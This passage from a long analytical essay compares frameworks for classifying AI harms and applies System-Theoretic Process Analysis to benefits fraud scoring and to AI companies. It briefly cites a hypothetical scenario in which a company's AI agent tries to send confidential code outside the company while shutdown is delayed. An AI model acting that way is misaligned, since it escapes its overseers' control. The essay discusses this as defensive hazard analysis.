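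Hoffmann's scheme, built from recorded incidents, has six mechanisms of harm. Three are intentional: harm by design, misuse and attacks on AI systems. The unintentional ones are AI failures (89 of her 200 sampled incidents), failures of human oversight and integration harm. In 48 incidents, Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had misused an ordinary model or built a harmful one, because outsiders rarely know which model was involved. The harm was intentional either way, so resolving these cases would not change the balance between intentional and unintentional harm.

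That balance depends partly on how researchers treat borderline cases. Hoffmann, who treats unclear cases as unintentional, concludes that most incidents were unintentional. But the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, an undated summary of the same database, classifies 51% of incidents as intentional. The tracker uses Slattery and colleagues' categories, which count any expected outcome of pursuing a goal as intentional, which probably explains part of the gap. The mix has also changed over time. Malicious actors were behind 57% of the incidents reported in 2025, compared with 35% overall.

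Neither figure is a good guide to how common integration harm is. Journalists favour spectacular cases, and Hoffmann's method requires a specific event with a direct link to an AI system's behaviour. A fatal crash easily meets that requirement, but Hoffmann excludes gradual harms such as the loss of friendships to AI companions. Entries also differ greatly in size, since one may describe a single faked voice and another may combine many related cases. A count of entries could therefore give a prank on one celebrity as much weight as a scheduling practice that affected thousands of workers.

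### Four cases in five schemes

The table applies each scheme's definitions to the cases.

| | Dutch benefits | Patrol forecasts | Facebook's feed | Uber crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | Out of scope | Out of scope | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* | Out of scope | Out of scope | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| Shah and colleagues | Partly structural, partly no clear place | Structural, with doubts | Misalignment, later structural | Mistake and structural |
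| Slattery and colleagues | Human, intentional | Human and AI together, unintentional | Human, unintentional, later intentional | Human and AI together, unintentional |
| Hoffmann | AI failure and failure of human oversight | AI failure | Integration harm | AI failure and failure of human oversight |

Two of the rows exclude every case because none involved a general-purpose model. Adding another category would not change that. Hoffmann similarly criticizes policies that use a model's general capabilities, often measured by computing power, to predict how much harm it will do. Many of the incidents she studied involved simple, single-purpose systems.

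The Dutch nationality indicator does not fit clearly into the DeepMind scheme. The model's designers chose the indicator, so this was not misalignment, which requires a model to act against its designers' intent. It was not misuse either, because no user used the model against the tax authority. The authority could have removed the indicator on its own, so the harm does not meet the definition of structural risk. Shah and colleagues do list biased loan decisions under misalignment, but only where the designers would not endorse the reasons behind the bias.

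Facebook's feed changes category over time. In early 2018 its formula rewarded something other than what the company said it wanted, which Shah and colleagues would call a flawed specification, one of their two sources of misalignment. After managers read the warnings and kept the formula, it became harder to say that the results went against the developer's intent, even though the software had not changed in any relevant way.

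Patrol forecasts are hard to classify. Shah and colleagues limit mistakes to harm from a short series of outputs, but a feedback loop builds up over months, which suggests a structural risk. However, a single police department could weaken the loop by giving less weight to crimes its own patrols discovered, so the forecasts do not fully fit that category either. Shah and colleagues would probably agree, since they warn that their categories overlap and leave gaps.

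The harms these schemes leave out also have a large literature. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,780 papers on AI safety with 1,775 from the two main conferences on AI ethics. They found that concerns about software for managing workers and the lack of ways to contest automated decisions appeared almost exclusively in the ethics papers. Those topics cover Starbucks's schedules and the Dutch parents' blocked objections. Yet 95.4% of the papers across both sets did not engage substantively with the other field.

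A language model sorted the papers, and its agreement with the researchers was only moderate at first, so the exact percentage may be inaccurate. But the divide is too large for a few misclassified papers to explain. It suggests that the two-way split hides these harms mainly from people who read only about AI safety. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI models, similarly argues that debates on openness focus on people with bad intentions and neglect unsuitable deployments and well-meaning developers. It attributes many of today's most pressing risks to these two neglected sources.

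### Safety engineers already call these accidents

Several people who replied to Krueger denied that "accident" implies surprise. John Wentworth associates the word with a "painfully obvious risk that was not actually mitigated", which he thinks describes most industrial accidents. Erich Grunewald pointed out that people in aviation call every crash an accident, even though manufacturers know that some planes will crash and work hard to prevent it. He recalled that the safety engineer Nancy Leveson defines the word roughly as an unplanned and undesired loss. Steven Byrnes mentioned the Three Mile Island accident, a partial meltdown at an American nuclear plant for which official investigators blamed plenty of people.

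In this wider sense the Uber crash was an accident. Investigators routinely examine the incentives behind accidents, as the NTSB did when it criticised Uber's safety culture. So the objection succeeds for crashes and other failures that the deployer also regrets.

Leveson's definition of an accident, as Grunewald gives it, works less well for the Dutch parents. An office that demands a year's allowance back plans for the parent to lose that money, even though it may be wrong about who deserved it. Starbucks likewise meant its managers to send people home when sales were slow, to save wages. The definition does not say who has to find the loss undesirable. If the deployer's view counts, neither case is an accident. If the victim's view counts, almost every harm is undesired, and only the requirement that it be unplanned separates accidents from deliberate harms such as robbery.

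Krueger later explained that he objects less to the words "misuse" and "accident" than to treating them as the only options. Byrnes agreed and gave an example in which two countries each tell a powerful AI to win a war, and humanity dies in the crossfire. Both AIs tried to do what their generals wanted, so Byrnes would not call the outcome an accident by his definition, and he would not necessarily say that either country had misused its AI.

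Byrnes still wants a way to distinguish an AI that does what its designers intended from one that does something they never wanted. He finds that newcomers tend to assume every warning about AI is about bad people, even after many corrections. That is a good reason to keep the distinction, but it doesn't require calling every harm from a system that works as intended misuse.

### Is a known harm misuse?

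One could instead broaden "misuse" to cover the leftover cases. A company that knows its system is hurting people and keeps using it has, in a sense, chosen the harm. Krueger wrote that "a known side-effect is not an accident". Rob Bensinger, another commenter, defended the two categories by saying they depend on whether developers intended the bad result. Krueger asked whether "intend" meant that they sought that result or only that they could have predicted it.

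Lawyers distinguish more degrees than that. A comment on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post that Krueger recommends as an introduction to the subject, lists five:

- **Intent:** the person wants the harm.
- **Oblique intent:** the person knows that the harm will be a side effect.
- **Recklessness:** the person knows that there is a chance of harm.
- **Negligence:** the person should have known that there was a chance of harm.
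- **Accident:** nobody could have expected the person to know.

Applied informally, the scale describes these cases better than "misuse" and "accident" do. Dutch managers assumed that a fifth of the parents in a suspect group were honest and stopped payments to the whole group anyway. They acted with oblique intent towards that fifth. If the honest share was much larger, they were reckless or negligent towards the other honest parents, since nobody had checked the figure. Facebook may have been only negligent when it introduced its formula, but it was at least reckless once its data scientists had described the effects.

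The Uber engineers' conduct is harder to classify as misuse or accident. One reader of *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* objected to calling the crash just an accident, because the engineers must have realised that disabling the brakes would probably make the car less safe. The NTSB's account is somewhat more favourable to the engineers, since false alarms gave Uber a technical reason to delay braking. Even so, a company that removes one safeguard without checking that another works is at best negligent.

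If oblique intent were enough for misuse, the word would cover much that most people accept. Any office that checks benefit claims knows it will trouble some honest people, and any hospital that performs surgery knows some patients will die. Knowing about such harm matters for blame, but whether the harm is justified depends on its size, the benefits and whether a less harmful method exists.

The usual defences against misuse would also be useless here. Shah and colleagues propose vetting users, training models to refuse harmful requests, monitoring for suspicious activity and protecting models from theft. These defences assume that the developer opposes what the user is doing. Facebook both built and used its ranking algorithm, so there was no outside user to block.

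The definition of intent in *The AI Risk Repository* comes close to this wider sense of misuse. It counts an expected outcome as intentional, so Starbucks's late schedules after August 2014 would get the same code for intent as an app for faking nude photographs. Hoffmann would put the two cases on opposite sides of her scheme. Both choices are defensible, but anyone comparing the resulting statistics needs to know that they differ.

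### Systems that never worked

Another objection is that many of these systems failed, so "accident" or "malfunction" covers them after all. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, makes a well-known argument of this kind. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite it for the point that people who fear losing control of AI presume a functionality that deployed systems often lack.

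Much evidence supports the objection. Rotterdam's fraud model did little better than chance, Plainfield's crime forecasts were nearly always wrong, and Uber's software could not recognise a woman pushing a bicycle. People who assume that a system works may spend years debating the ethics of a product that should not have been sold.

But some of the harmful systems did work. The hospital algorithm predicted the costs of Black and white patients about equally well, and the patrol forecasts in Los Angeles were more accurate than the analysts' predictions. ShotSpotter's alerts would delay responses to emergency calls even if every alert were correct.

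It is also not always clear what counts as a failure. Hoffmann's definition includes biased output, and one of her examples is COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to assess whether defendants would reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. A gap like this can appear without any malfunction. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people in group A will reoffend, and 300 of 1,000 in group B. In both groups, a tool flags 70% of the people who will reoffend, and 70% of its flags are correct. It then wrongly flags 30% of the people in group A who won't reoffend, but only about 13% of those in group B.

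| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correct flags | 350 | 210 |
| False flags | 150 | 90 |
| People who will not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Share of them wrongly flagged | 30% | 13% |

The tool is equally good for both groups by two ordinary measures, yet innocent people in group A are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in the other group. Whether the tool has failed depends on which measure its specification includes. Unequal errors alone therefore can't prove a malfunction, though the example doesn't show that COMPAS worked well.

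Incentives matter even when a system clearly doesn't work, because they affect how long people keep using it. Raji and Dobbe describe an IBM system for recommending cancer treatments, on which the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years. Privacy laws kept it from using patients' records, so it learned from guidelines and journal articles, and its advice was often too general to help. Doctors never had enough confidence to use it on real patients, and the programme shut down. Rotterdam, by contrast, used its poor fraud model for years. A doctor who follows bad advice may be held responsible for a patient's death, while a pointless fraud investigation mostly harms the person investigated.

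Raji and Dobbe also note that official reports rarely attribute such failures to technology alone. So this objection is right that analysts should check whether a system works, but a malfunction does not rule out a bad incentive.

### Does "structural" let people off?

Rohin Shah, the DeepMind paper's lead author, disagreed with Krueger about whether "accident" or "structural" does more to excuse those responsible. In a reply to the 2023 post, he argued that calling a product's harm an "accident" leads people to ask why nobody dealt with the problem. His example was Boeing's 737 MAX crashes, which people call accidents while blaming Boeing. To him, "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong.

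Krueger called this a good point. He still thought "structural" was often the more accurate description, and worried that "accident" leads people to think AI developers only need to be more careful, even though incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful.

Replacing both words with a harsher one also has a drawback. When Evan Murphy, another commenter, suggested "gross negligence" or "recklessness", Bensinger replied that researchers who don't feel reckless at work would conclude that the warning was not about them. Officials who believe they are following the rules might respond the same way, and many people in the Dutch benefits office were following them.

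Shah's worry is justified where people use "structural" to end an inquiry. But calling a harm structural needn't end the inquiry, because the incentives behind it usually come from somebody's decision, such as the Dutch business case or Facebook's rule for judging changes to its ranking. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test can also help identify who had the power to stop the harm.

Experts can also blame particular organisations while recognising the pressure on them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study of 272 experts, who mostly held different people responsible for AI risks from those they considered most vulnerable. The study describes this as moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears the consequences, and concludes that, without outside constraints, those most responsible have structural reasons not to act. Other dangerous industries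 counter this with compulsory standards, enforcement and legal liability, which are new or missing in AI. On this view, holding a company responsible is one way to change its incentives, so blame and structural explanation support each other.

Each company bears less responsibility when companies are really racing each other. If a company would lose most of its customers by finishing its safety tests, it is fairer to blame it for lobbying against common rules than for skipping tests that its competitors also skip. A company that says it has no choice should still have to show that, because the excuse is easy to make.

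### A category too broad to act on

Shah and colleagues call structural risks a much bigger category than the others, and their list supports this. It includes lost friendships, rising inequality, lasting dictatorships and the question of how to treat conscious AI systems. One policy, or one team in a company, probably could not deal with all of these.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats structure as a perspective on any risk. Taking this perspective means asking how incentives lead even competent, well-meaning people to do harm. The same risk may also involve malice or incompetence. For example, a structural incentive like prestige might lead a developer to publish a model that a propagandist then misuses to spread lies.

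If structure is a perspective, it makes no sense to ask what share of the risk is structural. Suppose a crash happens only when the software fails and a safeguard is also missing because of commercial pressure. Either better software or removing the pressure would prevent every such crash. If an analyst measured each cause's share by the crashes that removing it would prevent, each share would be 100%, and the total would be 200%.

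This is a problem for Krueger's claim that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural. If the claim is about shares of the total risk, it assumes that structural risk is a separate category, which the post he recommends warns against. The claim makes more sense as a prediction that changing incentives would remove most of the risk. Someone could then compare that prediction with the likely effect of better alignment research.

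The structural perspective can also be applied to almost anything, because nearly everything people do, including theft, has some incentive behind it. It is therefore useful only if it leads to a different remedy, which it often does. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* mentions regulation, liability, compulsory insurance and transparency rules as ways to make those who create a risk pay for it. None of these suits every item on Shah and colleagues' list, but they would suit welfare offices, social media companies and car makers fairly well.

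*The AI Risk Spectrum* sorts risks into three categories (misuse, misalignment and systemic risks) and adds "risk amplifiers", which make the risks in every category more likely and more severe. Competition can then count as a cause of misuse and misalignment, while slower social harms still have their own category.

### Three questions instead of two boxes

A simpler alternative is to ask three separate questions about each case. Did anybody seek or foresee the harm? Did the system fail to do what its specification required? Would the deployer have to give up something it values to correct the problem? Asking only whether the deployer gains from the system would not help much, because nearly every deployer does.

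| | Sought or foreseen? | Malfunction? | Costly to correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch benefits | Foreseen but underestimated | Mostly no | Yes, it would miss its savings target |
| Patrol forecasts | Probably not at first | No | Somewhat, for commanders |
| Facebook's feed | Foreseen after warnings in 2018 | No | Yes, by its own engagement measure |
| Uber crash | Some risk foreseen | Yes | Yes, in slower or rougher test drives |
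| Hospital cost algorithm | No | No | Probably little |

The hospital algorithm shows what the third question adds. The answers about intent and malfunction are the same for it as for an early patrol forecast, and it harmed many patients. But its manufacturer helped to fix it soon after researchers pointed out the problem, whereas the Dutch benefits office and Facebook persisted for years. How much an organization would lose by correcting a harm may therefore predict how long the harm lasts. Five hand-picked cases can't establish that, and Facebook's case partly counts against it, because the company took until 2020 to stop rewarding angry reactions even though doing so did not reduce activity on its platform.

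Asking separate questions also allows an investigator to answer "yes" to more than one. The Uber crash can be both a software failure and a result of commercial pressure, so an investigator who finds the bug still has a reason to ask about the bonuses. Investigators can also change their answers as evidence comes in, which is useful in the Facebook case because the important change was in what managers knew.

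Replacing the two categories with three questions has drawbacks. "Misuse" and "accident" can be explained to a minister in a minute, and they point quickly to people who can help, such as police officers and engineers. Three sets of answers don't produce a single total, so it is harder to report what fraction of incidents belongs to each type. The questions about foresight and cost also depend on internal documents that usually become public only through leaks, lawsuits or inquiries, so for most incidents in a public database the answer to them would be "unknown".

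Agreement between analysts would probably fall too. If two analysts give the same answer to each of the three questions 90% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all three only about 73% of the time. Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested whether independent users of their scheme code new risks the same way. Judging what a correction would cost a company is also harder than judging whether a risk arises before or after deployment.

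The third question also has the same answer for an organisation that is reluctant to correct a problem and one that is trapped by competition. Correction would set back both the Dutch benefits office and a company in a race, so the answer would be "yes" for both. An analyst who answers "yes" therefore has to ask whether the setback comes from a target that the organisation or its superiors could change, or from rivals who would carry on regardless.

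## Threat models that include the institution using the system

The usual threat model consists of a source of danger, such as a criminal or a faulty model, a capability, a path to harm and a victim. For example, a swindler uses a chatbot's fluent writing to send thousands of convincing emails to pensioners. This framework leaves out who set an organisation's targets and who could change them. An analyst needs that information to learn whether a target or a rival keeps the organisation from correcting a harm.

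The same headings produce a sensible list of threats for a benefits fraud score. Hackers could steal claimants' records, a gang could work out which answers keep a score low, and a bug could mix up two people's files. The list leaves out the case where the agency stops an honest person's payments because a model that was working correctly flagged them. The agency isn't attacking anyone, and it may be following its procedures carefully. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* avoids the term "threat modelling" because it implies a threat actor, and some AI risks don't clearly have one.

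### Losses without a broken part

Engineers used to explain accidents mainly as chains of failed parts and human errors. In the early 2000s Nancy Leveson proposed treating them as failures of control instead. Her version of systems safety counts managers, rules and regulators as parts of the system, and treats safety as a property of the whole. *Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector* (Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues, 2024) points out that, on this view, a system can be reliable and still unsafe. For example, a fraud score that wrongly flags the same honest claimant every month is reliable because its output is consistent, but it still harms the claimant.

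*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes cases in which every part of a control loop operates properly, but the state of the system and its surroundings still leads to harm. Ordinary engineering checks can miss these cases. Engineers ask whether they built the system right and whether they built the right system, but Kroll and colleagues argue that neither question generally captures how a complex system behaves in real use.

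Charles Perrow's older theory, published in 1984, holds that some accidents are inevitable in systems that are complex and tightly coupled, where trouble in one part spreads quickly to others. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) applied this theory to AI and found malicious intent in only 8 of the 92 incidents then in the AI Incident Database, though later counts put the share much higher. In Perrow's "normal accidents", the operators can't understand what is happening. That describes the Dutch benefits case only in part. Senior officials expected some honest parents to lose their payments, while staff elsewhere misunderstood records they relied on. Leveson's approach covers both, because it examines who controls whom and with what information.

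### The four steps of STPA

Leveson and John Thomas turned her theory into a procedure called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, adapted it to AI. It has four steps:

1. Name the losses, which are outcomes that somebody with a stake in the system cannot accept, and the hazards, which are conditions that lead to a loss if circumstances are bad enough.
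2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what controls whom, by which actions, and what feedback comes back.
3. For each control action, ask how it could cause a hazard if someone takes it, fails to take it, takes it at the wrong time, or continues it for too long or stops it too soon.
4. Write loss scenarios that explain why a controller would act in that way, and change the system to prevent them.

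The third step does not assume that anything has failed. A manager can give an order correctly, and a computer can carry it out correctly, even when the order does harm.

### A fraud score from ministry to court

Suppose a ministry sets a yearly savings target for an agency that pays housing benefit. A vendor has trained a model on closed cases to predict which claims will end with a caseworker recording an overpayment. The vendor's contract requires that caseworkers record an overpayment in at least 30% of the claims the model flags. A flag suspends the claimant's payment until a caseworker has examined the file, and claimants can appeal to a court.

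The analysis starts with three losses: someone entitled to the benefit goes without money they need, someone repays a debt they don't owe, or a fraudster keeps public money. The hazards include a suspended payment that nobody has checked, a wrong decision that stays in force, and an unproven overpayment recorded as proven.

| Controller | What it controls | Control action | Feedback it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
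| Ministry | Agency | Sets the savings target and the rules | Total money recovered |
| Agency | Vendor | Writes the specification and renews the contract | Share of flags ending in an overpayment |
| Agency | Caseworkers | Sets how many cases to close | Cases closed |
| Vendor | Model | Trains and updates it | Recorded outcomes of closed cases |
| Model | Claimant's payment | Suspends it when the score is high | None |
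| Caseworker | Claimant's payment | Restores it, ends it or demands money back | Documents from the claimant |
| Court | Agency | Overturns decisions | Appeals that reach a hearing |

The claimant controls nothing and can only send documents or appeal. The model counts as a controller because its flag suspends a payment before any person acts, though officials might call it a support tool. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon found the same ambiguity in a hospital warning system, which in effect became a controller if the hospital required doctors to use it.

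The third step applies the same four questions to a caseworker and a minister.

| The action is harmful when | Stopping a payment | Setting a savings target |
|---|---|---|
| Someone takes it | The claimant is entitled to the money | The target exceeds the fraud there is to find |
| Nobody takes it | A gang keeps collecting under stolen names | The agency stops looking for fraud |
| The timing is wrong | Nobody has read the claimant's documents yet | Nobody has yet estimated how much fraud there is |
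| It lasts too long | The documents have already proved entitlement | Fraud has fallen since the ministry set the target |

The second row keeps the analysis from treating enforcement itself as the danger. An agency that never stopped a payment would avoid the first loss but cause the third.

#### What each actor gains and can see

STPA does not require analysts to record who profits from a control action. Incentives may come up in the fourth step, when analysts ask why someone would act unsafely, but they would be harder to overlook if analysts had to list them for every actor.

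| Actor | What it gains | Harm it bears | What it can see | Can it stop the system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry | Lower spending | A scandal, perhaps years later | Yearly totals | Yes |
| Agency | A met target | Little until a scandal | Flags, recoveries and appeals | Yes, but it would miss its target |
| Vendor | Fees and a renewed contract | Lost business if the hit rate falls | Recorded outcomes, no claimants | No, the agency could hire another vendor |
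| Model | Nothing | None | Data on each claim | No |
| Caseworker | A met quota | Blame for a missed fraud | One file at a time | Only for one claimant |
| Claimant | Benefits that fraud does not drain | Lost income, debt or eviction | A letter | No, but they can appeal |
| Court | Nothing | A longer waiting list | Contested cases | Only if somebody challenges the method |

The ministry could end the scheme immediately but sees only a total, while the claimant knows what went wrong but has no power to stop it. The agency has both the information and the power, but it also has the most to lose by using them.

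### Harm with no attacker and no malfunction

The fourth step produces at least four scenarios in which the model works, everybody follows the rules and claimants still suffer.

#### A target that outlives the fraud

In the first year the agency recovers €3,000 from each of 4,000 fraudsters and meets its €12 million target. The checks deter people, so the next year there are only 2,000 fraudsters, and the agency recovers €6 million from them. The target is still €12 million, so the agency makes up the difference by legally reclaiming €500 each from 12,000 people who sent in a form late. The ministry sees €12 million in both years and concludes that nothing is wrong.

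Changing the target from a sum to a share would prevent this. If an independent audit office estimated the total amount of fraud each year, the ministry could ask the agency to find, say, half of it. When fraud fell by half, €6 million would meet the target, and the late forms would no longer help.

#### A correct ruling that comes too late

A flag from the system immediately suspends a tenant's rent money. The caseworker takes the full eight weeks allowed to examine the file and wrongly confirms the suspension. After two months of missed rent, the landlord starts eviction proceedings. Every office meets its deadline, but the tenant has already lost the flat when the court, nine months after the flag, rules for the tenant and orders the agency to pay everything it owes.

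A more accurate model would make such cases rarer but would not help this tenant. The agency could instead keep paying until a caseworker has established an overpayment and the time for an appeal has passed. For suspected identity theft, it could keep an emergency power to suspend payment for 14 days. Payment would then restart unless a caseworker renewed the suspension and gave a reason, so a backlog at the office would not prolong it.

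#### A model that learns who gives in

The agency offers to close any case if the claimant repays in instalments. Some honest people accept because a dispute would cost them more, and caseworkers record these cases as overpayments. The vendor retrains the model on these records every year, so the model gradually learns to pick out people who pay without arguing.

In the first year, 300 of 1,000 flags end in a recorded overpayment, 250 for fraud and 50 for honest people who gave in. A few years later, 400 of 1,000 do, 200 for fraud and 200 for honest people who gave in. The vendor can truthfully report that the hit rate has risen from 30% to 40%, well above what its contract requires, even though the model now finds a fifth less fraud.

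The remedy is to record settlements under a separate code. The agency would let the vendor train only on cases where a caseworker had established the overpayment from evidence, and would correct the record whenever a court overturned a decision.

#### An appeal court that never hears the strong cases

Out of 1,000 appeals, the agency's lawyers concede the 400 strongest before a hearing, so those claimants get their money sooner. The court hears the other 600 and overturns the agency's decision in 60, and no judge has a reason to examine the scoring method. The ministry learns that judges uphold the agency 90% of the time, although the agency was wrong in 460 of the 1,000 cases.

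To prevent this, the ministry could require the agency to report concessions as well as judgments. If the two together exceeded, say, 20% of appeals, an ombudsman (an official outside the agency who investigates complaints against public bodies) could examine the method itself and suspend its use.

### What published analyses have found

The Dutch childcare benefits case is a real counterpart to the invented scenarios. *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems* (Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, 2025) used STPA to analyse it and found that several divisions of the tax authority entered and changed fraud signals in one database, each by its own standards, so caseworkers couldn't tell who had registered a signal or acted on it. The authority also kept a monitoring list of suspected people, who stayed on it for an average of 4.8 years. Any new signal about someone on the list sent their file to a caseworker, and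 until 2019 the authority used data from the list to train its risk models.

The third finding concerns a tick box called "1x1", which marked cases that needed further assessment. Staff at the national debt collection centre were misinformed and believed that a tick meant proven fraud, so they refused the people affected a personal payment plan. Nothing in the software had to fail for this to happen. Enbergs and colleagues already knew how the scandal had ended, so their study doesn't show that STPA would have predicted it.

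*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines a tool that a Dutch municipality still uses to advise caseworkers on whether applicants are eligible for welfare. The tool encodes welfare law as rules. In its public register of algorithms, the municipality stresses that a caseworker makes the final decision. A participant from a civil society group objected that the register could not show the conditions in which caseworkers decide, such as time pressure or having to justify any departure from the tool's advice.

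Complaints went back to the caseworker responsible for the case, and the municipality did not track error rates. In its own assessment, the municipality called errors "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. A series of similar mistakes could therefore look like unrelated complaints, and nobody would ask the developer to correct them. These weaknesses could lead to harm, though De Troya and colleagues observed none and found no evidence that the tool had violated anyone's rights.

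#### Comparisons with other methods

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, compared STPA with an older method, Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), which lists how each part or step could fail. They applied both to software that generates images from text. For the stage of preparing training data, they found 22 possible problems with each method. Both lists included the risk that a filter for non-English text might remove new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups. Using STPA, they also found problems between teams. For example, the team responsible for ethics might send its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them.

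That is the kind of problem one would hope STPA finds, but the comparison is weak evidence that the method is better. The same researcher led both analyses, spending 10 to 12 hours on each, so ideas from one could easily have influenced the other.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon give a clearer example of a hazard that analysts can find only by considering the model and its user together. Dutch researchers were designing a system to warn doctors of blood poisoning in premature babies. An audit of the model alone could find it acceptably accurate, yet a baby could still die because a doctor trusted an imperfect alert too much or misread it.

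#### Inside AI companies

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) examines a hypothetical AI company that uses its own AI agent to do research on its confidential code. In one scenario, the safety team detects the agent trying to send code outside the company but delays shutting it down because of competitive pressure to finish important research. The security staff lack the authority to overrule the research managers.

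Mylius used STPA to check an earlier safety argument for the same setting. That argument was meant as a sketch, not a complete list, so STPA unsurprisingly added to it. The six losses in his analysis all fall on the company: intellectual property, productivity, reputation, money, legal compliance and the ability to operate. He notes that a full analysis might include other people's losses, such as damage to national security. A company that considered only those six could complete every step correctly without considering harm to its customers or the public.

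Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, combined what leading AI developers publish about their own controls into a description of a generic company and checked it for gaps. Four control actions, including pausing or restricting a system, had no named person or team to carry them out. The documents named somebody who could expand a system's use inside the company but nobody who could reduce it. Companies may well have such people and not say so, as Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge, but outsiders can't check.

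Carlucci and colleagues also describe how good controls could weaken without anyone making a mistake. Staff grant exceptions to the rules, remove alarms that have never caught anything and review more work in the same time. Each change is reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressures and reduce the safety margin. This is plausible and resembles what Williams and Yampolskiy call practical drift, but Carlucci and colleagues had no data from inside a company to show that it happens.

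### Two other ways to include the institution

STPA shows who could act differently but is less useful for explaining why an organisation sees its task as it does. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (Sarkar and Faik, 2026) addresses that question for organisations that decide which values a generative AI system should follow. The analyst first identifies the "logics" behind those decisions, such as those of the market, a profession or the state, and how they relate to one another. The analyst then examines which existing social arrangements the system disrupts, how organisations respond and what harms could follow.

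One technique in this framework is to count phrases in an organisation's documents. "Return on investment" suggests a corporate logic and "fairness metrics" a professional one. This could help explain why a ministry thinks of benefits mainly as savings. But word counts measure how an organisation describes itself, and an agency can write at length about fairness while rewarding its managers for recoveries. The framework also doesn't lead as directly to a specific fix, such as a new code for settlements.

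*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* breaks each of six catastrophic risks into a hazard, an event and a consequence, adds other sources of risk, and draws the steps between them as a flowchart. For the housing benefit score, the hazard might be the model's ability to rank claimants, the event a suspended payment and the consequence an eviction. The savings target could be another source of risk. A minister can follow such a chart more easily than a control structure.

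A one-way chain is less suitable for the model that learns who gives in, because the consequence changes the model and the cycle starts again. The paper recommends STPA for risks with non-linear causes. The two methods could work together, with a control structure to find the scenarios and a flowchart to explain the worst ones.

### Where should the analysis stop?

A control structure could keep growing until it included the whole country, since the ministry answers to parliament, parliament answers to voters, and voters read newspapers. Delfos and colleagues accept that the boundary is arbitrary, but say it should include the parts that the system's designer controls. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon compare the designer to a building firm that can put up safety fences on the roof it is repairing but not on the neighbour's.

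That rule is practical for a builder but risky for an agency. The agency doesn't control its savings target, so its analysts could leave out the target and, with it, the first scenario. A better test is whether changing an actor's behaviour would block one of the scenarios. The ministry passes because it can change the target. Newspaper readers pass only if the analyst can name something specific they would do differently. Separate analyses for the agency and the ministry might be better still.

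### Would another analyst find the same hazards?

Carlucci and colleagues say that different analysts would plausibly produce different control structures and hazards from the same documents. In a Dutch municipality, staff added the politicians who commission and approve the tool to the map, while civil society groups added courts and other places to complain. The ombudsman's staff added the least. One of them called the mapping a "completely different way of thinking" from their own work, which starts with the person affected.

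These differences make a single analysis unreliable as proof that a system is safe. Each group noticed things the others had missed, and Rismani, Dobbe and Moon recommend using several analysts with different backgrounds and comparing their lists. If a second team kept finding serious new scenarios, the first list would be incomplete.

### A list without probabilities

STPA doesn't estimate how likely a scenario is. Its supporters argue that such estimates tend to leave out risks that are hard to measure, and that fixing those risks matters more than measuring them. Mylius adds that data on the most serious AI risks are sparse. But an agency with forty scenarios and money to fix five must still choose among them, and Carlucci and colleagues deliberately leave their own hazards unranked.

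Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) ranks failures by scoring each from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplying the scores. The result can look more exact than it is. A rare but nearly fatal failure might score 9 × 2 × 5 = 90, the same as a common nuisance at 3 × 6 × 5, though few people would consider them equally urgent.

A welfare agency has less excuse for lacking data than an AI company worried about a disaster that has never happened. The agency closes thousands of cases a year and could count how many suspensions it reverses and how long they last. It could use STPA to decide what to count, then rank the scenarios by the results.

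### Who commissions the analysis?

The agency best placed to pay for an analysis might also be embarrassed by its findings, and it would choose the analysts, supply the documents and decide what to publish. The Dutch municipality's register recorded that officials had assessed privacy and fundamental rights, but not who took part or what they found. An agency could report an STPA in the same way.

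Systems safety may even appeal to a defensive institution, because it discourages blame. Delfos and colleagues describe a trade-off between safety and accountability, because people are more willing to explain what went wrong if they don't expect punishment for it. That argument is more convincing for a caseworker who misread a file than for a minister who kept a target after learning how the agency met it. An STPA should not replace a court case or a parliamentary inquiry.

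Cost gives institutions another reason to do the work badly or not at all. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people who manage ethical risks at six companies and concluded that STPA and FMEA could add useful structure but would be hard to fit into a fast-moving industry. The cost can be small. According to Mylius, two Google engineers working part-time for five months used STPA to find defects that had probably contributed to at least four major incidents. But those incidents concerned the reliability of Google's own services, so Google had a strong reason to pay for the work.

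Outside access would help where the institution has less to gain. Carlucci and colleagues propose that AI companies publish summary figures and give the full operational data to an auditor in confidence. A benefits agency could do the same, since claimants' files are private and fraudsters could exploit the threshold if it were published. The auditor would need a right to the data that the agency could not withdraw after a critical report.

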